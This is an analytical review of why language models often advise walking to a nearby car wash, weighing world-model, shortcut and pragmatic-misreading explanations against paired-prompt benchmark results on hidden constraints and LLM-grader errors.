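There is good evidence that language models can form a working picture of a situation. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave language models short texts in which things change, for instance when someone pours chemicals from one beaker into another. They could infer the current state of things, imperfectly, from the models' internal activity, and altering that activity changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and editing that record changed which moves it predicted.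 These experiments refute the claim that a system trained on sequences of symbols can't form a world model, but they don't show that a chatbot forms one when someone asks about an errand.

Today's models also do things that would be very hard without keeping track of a complicated situation. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was astonished that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a program of 100,000 lines and still say to walk to the car wash. Restructuring a program requires keeping track of what each part depends on, which is much harder than keeping track of where one car is. Karpathy thinks this happens because companies train models heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics. If he is right, models may have learned to track situations carefully where training rewarded it, but only inconsistently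 elsewhere.

The skill is also fragile where models do have it. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems and tested four reasoning models. The models either wrote the plan themselves or translated the problem into a formal language for a planning program to solve. The added sentence consistently halved performance. Part of the drop may be because a constraint makes a problem harder for anyone. But performance fell even though the prompts stated the constraints outright, which the car wash question doesn't do.

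### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the second view is that a model has no representation of where the car is or what would move it. If so, the model should do badly when asked where the car will be after its owner walks, unless it has seen nearly the same sentence before. Extra facts and extra thinking should help little, because the model would have no picture to add them to. A fair test would use several moves that nobody has written about. For example, Ana walks to the car wash while her brother drives her car to the station, and she then takes a bus to the station and drives home. A system that relied on familiar phrases should lose track of the car as the number of moves grows.

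In the weak version of this view, the model can build a working picture of the situation but doesn't do so reliably, or builds one and then doesn't use it. If so, it should answer direct questions about the car correctly but still often say "walk", and small changes to the prompt should have a large effect on its answers.

Most of the evidence favours the weak version. Opper gave several models the question with the car wash only two feet away and showed them one another's answers. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answer to "drive", but only after Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer had included the decisive fact that walking would leave the car behind, so the change proves little by itself. But another reply in the discussion included the suggestions that at that distance a hose might reach the car where it stood, and that the owner could push the car into position. It is hard to see how a model would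 produce these suggestions without some picture of the scene.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's experiment, gives an example of the other half of the weak version, in which the model has a picture but doesn't consult it. In one condition, the model answered the car wash question 20 times under a long system prompt. Seven replies stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and six recommended driving, but only two did both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 20 × 7/20 × 6/20 = 2.1 replies to do both. Twenty replies are too few to rule out a connection, and a program counted them by matching phrases, so it may have misread some. Even so, about five replies stated the fact that settles the question but didn't clearly recommend driving.

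The weak version of this view, which allows that a model can picture the situation, is very close to the shortcut explanation. Both hold that the model has the knowledge but that the knowledge doesn't determine its answer. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the conspicuous distance, yet they describe the models as "completely ignoring" the need to bring the car, and a supporter of the weak version could say the same.

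The remaining dispute is over whether the need for the car affects the model's answer at all. On the shortcut view, it does, but the distance outweighs it. On the weak version of the second view, the model often doesn't take the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* found that replacing the coffee shop with a car wash lowered the decision score in all seven models, so the errand had some effect, though in six of them not enough to produce the right answer.

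Leaving the distance out of the question would help distinguish the two explanations. Most models should then say "drive" if the short distance causes the error. If the cause is instead that they fail to picture where the car is, many should still get it wrong, depending on what else in the wording suggests walking.

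## Third view: the model reads the question as asking something else

According to the third explanation, the model answered a different question, one to which "walk" was a sensible answer. The speaker never says where the car is. If it is already at the car wash, or if the trip has some purpose other than washing it, walking 50 metres is good advice. The first two explanations assume instead that "drive" is the right answer and that the model failed to reach it.

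The best argument for this view is that the question is very odd. People seldom ask questions when the answer is obvious to them, and someone about to get their car washed doesn't wonder whether to bring the car. So a listener who takes "Should I walk or drive?" as sincere has reason to think that both are possible, and to look for a situation where they are. The speaker may have dropped the car off this morning and could collect it on foot or in a partner's car. Or they may want to check the queue or, as in an example from *The Model Says Walk*, buy a gift card. None of these trips requires the speaker to bring the car.

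Chatbots may be especially inclined to assume that users' questions are sincere and consistent. A programmer's request often makes no sense until the model has opened the files it refers to, and a model that questioned every odd request would be tiresome to work with. A Hacker News commenter guessed, plausibly, that this is why some models make that assumption.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposes a *cooperative principle*, under which people in a conversation expect one another to contribute whatever its shared purpose requires at that point. Grice then lists four groups of more specific maxims, and each group is relevant to the car wash question.

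| Maxims | What they ask of a speaker | Applied to the car wash question |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | If the car were somewhere unusual, the speaker would mention it |
| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for | The speaker really does want to wash the car |
| Relation | Be relevant | The speaker mentions the 50 metres because the distance matters |
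| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | The speaker has no hidden meaning in mind |

When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an assumption that would make it cooperative. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way an *implicature*. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but the listener will wonder why prison came up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats a more ordinary example. A driver who is low on petrol is told there is a station round the corner, and assumes the station is open because mentioning it would otherwise be pointless.

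A course handout, *Grice's System*, sets out how a listener works out an implicature, and the same steps lead to "walk". The speaker has asked whether to walk or drive, and nothing suggests that they are being uncooperative. They couldn't sincerely ask this, or think the distance relevant, unless walking would do. The listener concludes that walking would do, and so the speaker doesn't need to bring the car. Grice's examples are mostly statements, but the argument also applies to questions, because someone who sincerely asks a question doesn't already know the answer.

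The argument fails if the speaker isn't sincere. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and someone who asks a trick question does this on purpose. Kévin and most of the people who repeated the question in February 2026 were testing the models and had no car to wash.

### Answering the goal as well as the words

In the late 1970s, James Allen and Raymond Perrault developed a program that played an information clerk at a railway station. In one of their examples, a traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk gives both the time and the gate because it infers that the traveller wants to catch the train and will need to find it. In this process, called *plan recognition*, the listener works out which plan a question belongs to and gives an answer that helps the plan succeed.

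In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen describe rules that such a listener could use. One rule is that someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects too. A shop assistant who hears "Where are the steaks?" can infer that the customer wants steaks, and reply by asking how many. The rules give only plausible conclusions, so the program also needs ways to rate them. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time, but a parent dropping a child at the station may only want to hear "yes".

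In the car wash question, these rules let the listener infer that the speaker would walk or drive to get to the car wash, and wants to be there to get the car cleaned. The listener should then notice that the speaker will need the car there, just as the clerk notices that the traveller will need the gate. So plan recognition favours "drive", unless the listener also assumes that the speaker has a workable plan and has already arranged to get the car there. A helpful listener has to decide whether to trust the speaker's plan or correct it, and on the third view, the models answer as if the plan will work.

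Psychologists have since studied how people adjust their answers to the asker's goal. In 1979, Herbert Clark reported phoning liquor shops to ask whether a bottle of bourbon cost more than five dollars. Shopkeepers were more likely to answer just yes or no if the caller had first said they had only five dollars to spend, since the exact price no longer mattered. Robert Hawkins, Noah Goodman and colleagues later built a probabilistic model of this behaviour. In their model, the person answering infers the asker's goal from the question and chooses the answer that serves it best.

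In 2023, Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues compared how people and language models answer questions of this kind. In one example, a customer asks a bartender for iced tea, and the bar has none. People tended to mention the closest substitute, such as iced coffee, while most of the models also mentioned drinks the customer was unlikely to want. GPT-3 answered as people did only after the researchers gave it an example with an explanation. Those models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But the third view assumes that models can infer a speaker's situation from the fact that the speaker asked, and the result means we can't take that skill for granted.

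### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how a careful listener could end up favouring "walk". All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in 95% of cases where someone wants to wash their car and mentions a nearby car wash, they need to bring the car, and in 5% they don't. Someone who needs to bring the car would hardly ever ask whether to walk, so give that a probability of 0.01. Someone who doesn't need to bring it might well ask, so give that a probability of 0.3. Then

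*P*(needs to bring the car | asks) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 0.0095 / 0.0245 ≈ 0.39.

Before hearing the question, the listener is 95% sure that the speaker needs to bring the car. Afterwards the listener is only 39% sure, so "walk" is more likely than not to be good advice. This happens because someone who doesn't need to bring the car is 30 times as likely to ask the question, which outweighs the starting odds of 19 to one.

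The calculation shows that the third view is coherent, but fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the result, so it doesn't show that a listener should answer "walk".

### Using Grice to argue for "drive"

The blog post *The Car Wash Test*, which its author drafted with Claude's help, uses Grice's maxims to reach the opposite conclusion. If the speaker doesn't mention anything unusual, the listener should assume the defaults: the car is with the speaker, it runs, and the speaker wants it washed at this car wash. This argument relies on the maxim of Quantity, since a speaker whose car was already at the car wash would know that the listener needed to be told.

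In the worked example, this lowers the figure of 0.3. That figure was the chance of asking the question at all, but the listener hears the question with no mention of where the car is. If two out of three people whose car was elsewhere would have mentioned it, the figure falls to 0.1. The other figure, 0.01, may be too low because it leaves out people who ask as a joke or a test. Raising it to 0.05 also changes the result a great deal.

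| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Chance of the question if the speaker needs to bring the car | Chance if not | Probability that the speaker needs to bring the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.01 | 0.3 | 39% |
| Most people with a car elsewhere would mention it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Some people ask as a joke or a test | 0.05 | 0.3 | 76% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

There is another reason to lower the 0.3. If the speaker's only car is already at the car wash, the speaker has nothing to drive there, so "Should I walk or drive?" is as odd as before unless there is a second car. Errands such as buying a gift card avoid this problem, but then "I want to wash my car" is a strange way to begin.

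A defender of the third view can reply that none of this shows the models used the right numbers. A model that overestimates how sincere users are would still misread the question and answer "walk". This is fair, but it also means we can't use Grice's theory to predict which answer to expect. The blogger Spicker makes the related point that a listener needs some idea of what the speaker wants before applying the maxims.

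Spicker's example is a different kind of misreading. Someone asked an AI assistant "Should I drive to the car wash?", and it recommended the 15-minute walk as better for health and the environment. Spicker argues that the speaker was asking whether this was a good time to get the car washed, and that the assistant took "drive" too literally. In that case the assistant interpreted too little, whereas on the third view as set out here, a model interprets too much by inventing a situation in which the question makes sense. A model that takes the question to be about short trips hasn't inferred anything about the speaker, and its mistake is hard to tell apart from the learned shortcut.

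### Informal tests on Hacker News

The best support for the third view comes from Hacker News. One commenter found that GPT-5.2 recommended walking even with its reasoning set to high, and suspected that the model was assuming the car was already at the car wash. When the commenter added "My car is currently at home," the model answered "drive," explaining that the goal was to get the car there. It also suggested walking over first to check for a queue.

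Another commenter tried two versions of the question on GPT-5.2, which answered "walk" to the plain version and "drive" when it began with "Try this brainteaser". The third view explains this, because people who set brainteasers aren't asking for advice, so there is no longer any reason to assume that walking would work. Another commenter reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered correctly when told it was taking an intelligence test.

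These reports are anecdotal, since the commenters mostly gave one answer per version and answers to this question vary from run to run. The commenter who added the car's location also reported that answer at a medium reasoning setting rather than the high one. Even if the effects are real, they have other possible explanations. "My car is currently at home" gives the car's location, but it also draws attention to the car, which should also help if the shortcut view is right. The word "brainteaser" may make the model check its answer more carefully.

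Jo's test is the closest controlled test of the location clause, and it doesn't favour the third view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still usually recommended walking when the user's profile placed the car in the driveway. If it had recommended walking only because it assumed the car was elsewhere, that information should have changed its answer. Jo's result and the Hacker News commenter's could both be right, since Jo used a different model and gave the car's location in the profile rather than in the question.

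In an example from Wu and colleagues, the car wash is "50 meters away from my home," and Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking. This is weaker evidence than Jo's because the question gives the location of the home but not of the car. One of the two replies called the question "trickier than it sounds" and still got it wrong, so flagging a possible trick doesn't always lead to the right answer.

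Two controlled experiments also relate to the brainteaser observation. Wu and colleagues warned two models that a request might rest on an impossible premise, and both then rejected more of the impossible requests. Fascendini and colleagues gave the same instruction with every item in their riddle experiment, so only the wording of the altered riddles could have led the models to look for a trick. Models therefore respond to the kind of question they seem to have been asked, as the third view requires. But neither experiment shows that a model treats an everyday question as evidence about the speaker's circumstances.

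### What the wrong answers leave out

If models assumed the car was already at the car wash, we would expect some of them to mention it, but they almost never do. In the wrong answers that Wunderlich and Jo describe, the models give other reasons, mainly the short distance.

Many wrong answers imply that the car is at home. In the reply that IBM prints, for example, the model objects to the time it takes to start the car and recommends driving "only if you're already in the car". The reply could be about a second car, but nothing in it suggests this. A short answer such as "walk, it's only a minute" could still come from a listener who assumed that the car was at the car wash, since people rarely state what they take for granted.

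In rare cases, the reply recommends walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. These replies fit the third view best, because this is what the speaker should do if the car is already there. They also looked like the best evidence for the second view. Since they don't mention that the car is at the car wash, we can't tell whether the model assumed it was or lost track of it.

*The Car Wash Test* reports a conversation that is harder to explain as a misreading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began its reply by restating the goal of getting the car washed, then recommended walking anyway. When the author pressed it, the model suggested workarounds, and it admitted the mistake only in its third reply. If it had assumed the car was already at the car wash, it could have said so. But this is a single conversation, and a model's later account of what it had assumed would be weak evidence in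 any case.

### Why not ask?

Someone unsure where the car was could ask, or could answer "drive, unless your car is already there." The models in these tests usually did neither. In the worked example, the listener ends up 39% sure of one reading and 61% sure of the other, and so has good reason to hedge rather than recommend walking without qualification.

One reply is that developers don't want their models to ask too many questions. Chris Hay told IBM that this would get annoying really quickly. Marina Danilevsky, who manages language technologies at IBM, said that people would go crazy if a model always asked what they meant, but that they also get mad when it jumps to conclusions. The other reply is that many of the tests left no room for hedging, because they considered only the two answers.

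Neither reply covers the conditional answer, which takes only a few extra words and doesn't make the user wait. The models in Kévin's original post and in Jo's experiment could have given it, since they were free to write what they liked. Even Wunderlich's models could have noted the assumption in their reasoning field.

### An ambiguous question and a resolved ambiguity

The third view combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the question is ambiguous. The second is that the model noticed the ambiguity, or at least responded to it, and settled on the reading in which the speaker doesn't need the car. The first claim could be true even if the model's answer depended only on the distance, so an answer of "walk" to an ambiguous question doesn't show that the model chose between readings.

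The first claim is true to a small extent, and more so for some versions of the question. *The Car Wash Test* mentions a version from Reddit that asks only whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, without saying that the speaker wants to wash a car. "Walk" is a much more reasonable answer to that version. The survey of 10,000 people didn't collect reasons, so we can't use it to judge how ambiguous the usual wording is.

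*The Model Says Walk* has better evidence about similar questions. Its raters could answer "both", "depends" or "neither" instead of choosing an action, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four out of five raters agreed on what to do. The remaining questions are therefore clearer than a random sample would be, but models still often missed presence constraints in them. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for those errors.

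To support the second claim, we would need to see a model's answer change when it is told where the car is, but not when it is told other things about the car. None of the observations so far shows this.

### What the view predicts

If models answer "walk" because they interpret the question as meaning that the car is already at the car wash, one clause about the car's location should correct the answer. In the worked example, suppose the car is already there in 90% of the cases where the speaker doesn't need to bring it. Adding "my car is at home" rules those cases out and raises the probability that the speaker needs to bring the car from 39% to 86%. The clause should work about equally well whether the car wash is 20 metres away or 200.

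A fair test would compare this clause with one that mentions the car but not its location, such as "my car is very dirty". If the third view is right, only the clause that gives the location should help much. If both clauses helped equally, a better explanation would be that any mention of the car makes a model more likely to take it into account. *The Model Says Walk* similarly compares a clause that states the hidden constraint with an irrelevant clause of the same length.

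The brainteaser observation suggests another test, which is to introduce the question with "This is a real situation, so please think carefully." This wording encourages as much care as calling the question a brainteaser, but makes it seem more sincere. If models answered "drive" more often with this introduction too, the word "brainteaser" probably worked by making them more careful. If they answered "walk" as often as before, or more often, that would be good evidence that they had been assuming the question was sincere.

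## Does the answer depend on the cue or on the hidden constraint?

A model that answers "drive" to the car wash question may have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may recommend driving for every errand, even to a coffee shop 50 metres away. Asking only about the car wash doesn't show which. *BrainBench*, for example, includes questions about things that must travel with their owner, and models got 40% of them right on average. These questions have no paired versions without the constraint, so a model that always recommended taking the car would do well on them.

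*The Model Says Walk*, which Yubo Li and colleagues published in March 2026 and later revised, uses paired prompts to solve this problem. Call the answer that is right when the constraint applies the *cautious answer*. For the car wash, it is "drive". Let *p*A be how often a model gives the cautious answer when the constraint applies, and *p*R how often it gives the same answer after the researchers have removed the constraint. The model's *selectivity* is the difference:

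*S* = *p*A − *p*R.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the cautious answer every time the constraint applied (*p*A = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it didn't (*p*R = 0.18), so its selectivity (*S*) is 0.82. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two versions, is (1 + *S*)/2 = 0.91. A model that always said "drive" would have *p*A = *p*R = 1, which gives a selectivity of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

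When a model gives the cautious answer although the constraint doesn't apply, it has *over-applied the constraint*. A little algebra shows how much an unpaired test flatters a model:

*p*A − (1 + *S*)/2 = ½ [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)].

The first term in the brackets is how often the model over-applies constraints, and the second is how often it misses them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference is half of 0.18, or nine percentage points. A model that misses constraints more often than it over-applies them would look worse on an unpaired test than it is.

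### Varying the distance

If the short distance causes the error, a model should give walking a lower probability as the car wash gets further away. The researchers tested this on seven open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a program can read the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". For both the car wash and a coffee shop, they used 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and five phrasings at each distance, which makes 140 prompts per model.

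For the coffee shop, the decision score should start above zero and fall below it as the trip gets longer. For the car wash, the score should be below zero at every distance, and a model that fully accounted for the constraint would produce a nearly flat line because the distance is irrelevant.

None of the seven did. In every model the car wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop curve, and the correlation between the two ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The errand did have an effect, which was to lower the curve. These are the results for the six models that got the question wrong at short distances:

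| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Distance at which the car wash score reaches zero | Average effect of the errand on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | about 800 m | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9 | about 2 km | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.8 | about 1 km | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.0 | about 1.5 km | −7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | about 1 km | −13.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | about 3 km | −1.9 |

Replacing the coffee shop with the car wash multiplies Qwen3.5-27B's odds of "drive" by several hundred thousand on average, but GPT-OSS-20B's by only about seven. Qwen3.5-27B still gets the question wrong at 10 metres because its bias towards walking short distances is so strong. The two models have almost the same score at that distance, so they would seem equally bad if we compared only their answers.

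The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose "drive" for the car wash. But its curve also follows the distance, and differs from the others mainly because it is low enough to stay below zero. The model would therefore get the answer wrong if the constraint had less effect on its score or the cue had more. Its results elsewhere suggest that this happens easily. It answered "drive" in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, and it does badly on other presence constraints.

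These scores show which answer a model favours before any reasoning. The researchers added "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities of the two options before the model wrote anything. This makes the results exactly repeatable, but models such as GPT-OSS normally reason before they answer. The sweep also covers only fairly small open models, so the curves of the largest commercial models may look different.

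### Removing the distance

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* also tested six of the models with the distance replaced by neutral wording. All six moved towards "drive". Adding the average change to each model's original score gives −5.1 for Qwen3-14B, −1.1 for Qwen3-4B, −0.5 for Qwen3.5-27B, −0.3 for Qwen3-8B, 0.1 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. Four of these scores now favour driving, one is close to zero and one still favours walking.

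The stated distance is therefore a large part of why these models say "walk". But most of the new scores are close to zero, and a model that had taken the need for the car into account should strongly favour driving once the distance is removed. There was also no coffee shop version for comparison. Without a distance, a model might favour driving to a coffee shop too, since people drive to most places.

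The first version also reported that the distance mattered between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal. These ratios are less impressive than they sound because the researchers divided the effect of contradicting the distance by the effect of contradicting the goal, which was close to zero for several models. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio very large and unstable. For Qwen3-8B, which had the ratio of 38, contradicting the goal had an effect of only 0.8, yet changing the errand in the distance sweep moved its score by 4.2 on average. A likely reason for the smaller effect is that the question still had a car wash as the destination after the stated goal changed.

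### Could two readings produce these curves?

The sweep also bears on the third view, on which the model takes the speaker not to need the car there. Suppose a model gives probability *q* to the reading in which the speaker has to bring the car, and 1 − *q* to the reading in which the speaker doesn't. On the first reading it always answers "drive". On the second it treats the trip like a trip to the coffee shop, for which its decision score is *c*. The odds of "walk" against "drive" for the car wash are then

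(1 − *q*) / (*q* + e^(−*c*)).

When the coffee shop is very close, *c* is large and e^(−*c*) is close to zero. The odds can't exceed (1 − *q*)/*q*, however short the trip, so the decision score can't exceed ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*]. In the worked example of a careful listener, *q* was 0.39, so the limit is about 0.4. All six models that got the question wrong scored well above that at 10 metres.

A smaller *q* allows a higher score. Qwen3-4B's score of 12.8 would require a *q* of about one in 360,000, meaning the model assigned almost no probability to the speaker needing the car. That is very hard to reconcile with a listener weighing two plausible readings. A *q* of about 8% would allow Qwen3.5-27B's score at 10 metres, so that score doesn't count against the third view.

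The shape of the curve is a better test. If *q* is small, the car wash curve should stay flat at its ceiling while the coffee shop score is above that ceiling, then fall with the coffee shop curve. The two should reach zero at almost the same distance. But Qwen3-4B first favoured driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 10 kilometres for the coffee shop. To favour driving to the car wash at 1 kilometre while still favouring a walk to the coffee shop, the model would need a much larger *q*. Even if its coffee shop score had dropped to 1 at that distance, *q* would have to be above 0.3.

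The third view can explain these curves only if *q* depends on the distance, rising from one in 360,000 to about a third. Someone who asks about a car wash 10 metres away may be less likely to need the car than someone who asks about one a kilometre away, but the extra distance doesn't seem to justify so large a change. A model that settled on a single reading wouldn't produce these curves either. It would treat the car wash exactly like the coffee shop, or always say "drive".

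A constant shift, where the errand subtracts a fixed amount from the score, fits better but not perfectly. At 10 metres, Qwen3-4B scored 26.7 for the coffee shop and 12.8 for the car wash, a gap of 13.9, while the average gap over all distances was 7.6. A ceiling would produce a gap that is widest at short distances, so a mixture of readings could play some part, even though it can't explain where the curves cross zero.

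### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

To find out whether other cues and constraints cause the same problem, the researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts based on 132 everyday scenarios. The cues include low prices and time savings as well as short distances. In one scenario, someone needs to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether it would be quicker to carry it alone or hire movers. The hidden constraint is that one person can't carry 500 pounds.

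Each of 14 models answered every prompt ten times. They were right 84.2% of the time overall but only 61.5% on presence constraints, the lowest for any kind of constraint. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that got the car wash right in the distance sweep, had the lowest overall score, at 70.6%, and was right 31.7% of the time on presence constraints.

The shortcut view predicts that stronger cues should cause more errors, but the HOB results don't clearly show whether they do. The researchers wrote some scenarios with strong, medium and weak cues. In the safe scenario, carrying it alone is "instant" in the strong version and a bit faster than scheduling movers in the weak one. The first version of the paper counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right, and accuracy was 62.8% with strong cues, 56.2% with medium ones and 59.6% with weak ones. Under the revised scoring, accuracy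 varies more across the three levels, from 70.0% to 84.3%. There are only 64 variants for the 132 scenarios, so the levels probably contain different questions, which may explain some of the differences in accuracy.

The distance sweep is better evidence on this point because it changes only the strength of the cue.

HOB also contains a rewrite of each scenario without the constraint, but the rewrites changed too much else to isolate the constraint's effect on accuracy. The safe became a desk lamp, for example, and the question became "I need to move a desk lamp upstairs. Quickest way?" This no longer mentions movers or carrying, so a model isn't choosing between the same two answers as before. When the researchers audited 100 rewrites, only four changed nothing but the constraint. In the first version, 12 of the 14 models did worse on the rewrites, by 18 percentage points on average across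 all the models. The researchers concluded that many correct answers came from a general preference for the cautious option, but the other changes could also have caused the drop.

### CORE-100

The revised paper adds a more careful set of 100 scenarios, called CORE-100. Each scenario has four versions. The constraint applies in the first but not in the second. The other two versions each add a clause to the first. One clause states the constraint, and the other is irrelevant but about the same length. Every model had to choose between two fixed answers, so a simple program could read the choice and no grader had to interpret it.

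The researchers drafted the texts with Claude. A pool of 22 trained annotators checked them, and two auditors also had to agree that each pair was sound. In the first round, 54 of 100 scenarios passed. The other 46 came from two more rounds, with 46 and 35 candidates. The researchers set their main analysis in advance and published the five changes they made afterwards.

In July 2026, ten models each answered all 400 prompts seven times. They ran with their providers' default reasoning settings, so many could reason before answering, unlike in the distance sweep.

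| Model | Cautious answer when the constraint applies (*p*A) | Cautious answer when it doesn't (*p*R) | Selectivity | Scenarios in which the model's usual answer was right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 80 |
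| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 41 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. They gave the cautious answer in 12% to 39% of cases where it wasn't needed, which is the opposite of the car wash mistake. An unpaired test would miss these errors and overstate every model's accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. It would also rank Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth, and put GPT-5.4 ahead of Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are both more selective.

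Llama 4 Scout gave the cautious answer 80% of the time when the constraint applied, but this unpaired score conceals how often the constraint made no difference to its usual answer. It usually gave the cautious answer to both versions in 39 scenarios and the tempting answer to both in 19. Together, these make up well over half of the scenarios.

Models may sometimes over-apply constraints because the question is oddly worded. Annotators rated the versions without the constraint as less natural, at 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 across the three rounds, compared with about 4 for the versions with it. People rarely ask whether to hire a van unless they have a reason to hire one, so a model could reasonably suspect that there is a reason. This is the third view's argument applied to the opposite mistake.

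### Presence constraints are the hardest

CORE-100 contains five kinds of constraint, and presence constraints again stand out. These figures combine all ten models:

| Kind of constraint | Example | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
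| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Procedural | The shop has already closed | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Models miss presence constraints 27% of the time and over-apply them 19% of the time. For every other kind of constraint, over-applying is the more common mistake. The car wash question involves a presence constraint, so it is a rather atypical example of how models handle hidden constraints.

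Models have trouble telling the version where the constraint applies from the version where it doesn't. They give the cautious answer less often when the constraint applies, but are about as cautious as they are elsewhere when it doesn't. If they were simply less cautious about questions of this kind, they would give the cautious answer less often in both versions.

Models also differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a presence constraint, while Llama 4 Scout gave the cautious answer only 28% of the time. When the constraint applied, GPT-5.4 was right every time on the other four kinds but only 47% of the time on presence. The set has only 16 presence scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap of 25 percentage points between presence and the other kinds (95% confidence interval 17 to 33) is too large to be chance.

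A short distance doesn't always mislead models. *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, the results page of the same project, describes a test in which someone has to get a sofa home over varying distances. Four of the six models kept recommending the right option even when the trip was very short. A short distance can therefore make models overlook the need to have the car at the car wash without making them overlook the weight of a sofa. One possible reason is that people often write about sofas and vans together, so the word "sofa" makes the right answer more likely, whereas nobody needs to write that the car has to come along to the car wash.

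### Stating the constraint

When the prompt stated the constraint, all ten models were right at least 95% of the time. Those that had missed the most constraints gained the most. Llama 4 Scout went from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 87% to 98%. The irrelevant clause improved no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points and made most models slightly worse, so the improvement came from stating the constraint, not from the extra words.

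This must have fixed most of the errors on presence constraints too. Llama 4 Scout still got about three scenarios in 100 wrong. Even if all of those errors were on presence scenarios, it would have got roughly three quarters or more of the presence scenarios right, compared with 28% before.

The improvement counts against the third view. If a model had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, being told that the car has to be there should not have changed its answer from "walk". A supporter could reply that a speaker would mention the constraint only if it mattered to the choice, so a listener who follows Grice's maxims would reconsider.

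### How people compare

The annotators gave the cautious answer 96.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 9.8% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.87. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as selective, at 0.88, and Llama 4 Scout is less than half as selective.

These human rates are too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Suppose 80% of all people would give the cautious answer to some question (the figure is invented). The researchers keep the question only if at least four out of five annotators give that answer. Some groups of five will fall short of that by chance, and the question is then dropped. Among the groups that reach it, the average agreement is 89%, while a new group would agree 80% of the time on average. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that a fair baseline needs annotators who had no part in the selection.

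If the bias means that a new group of people would score below 0.87, the best models are at least as selective as people on these questions. But trained annotators rating scenarios for a study are probably also more careful than the people in the Rapidata survey.

### A grader that knows about the constraint

Researchers often ask a language model to grade other models' answers, but the grades can be badly wrong when prompts are paired. To measure the problem, the team had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that the program had already read. The grading instructions described the scenario's hidden constraint in the same way for both versions, although the team had removed the constraint from one of them.

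GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on every answer to the other three versions, but on only 25 of 120 answers to the version without the constraint. The program counted 96 of those 120 as correct, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 as wrong. A grader that assumes the car must be there will reject "walk" as an answer about the coffee shop. When the researchers removed the description from the instructions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 480 answers.

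In this sample, the models over-applied the constraint in 24 of 120 answers (20%). With the faulty instructions, the figure would be 119 of 120 (99%), and models that could tell the two versions apart quite well would seem unable to do so.

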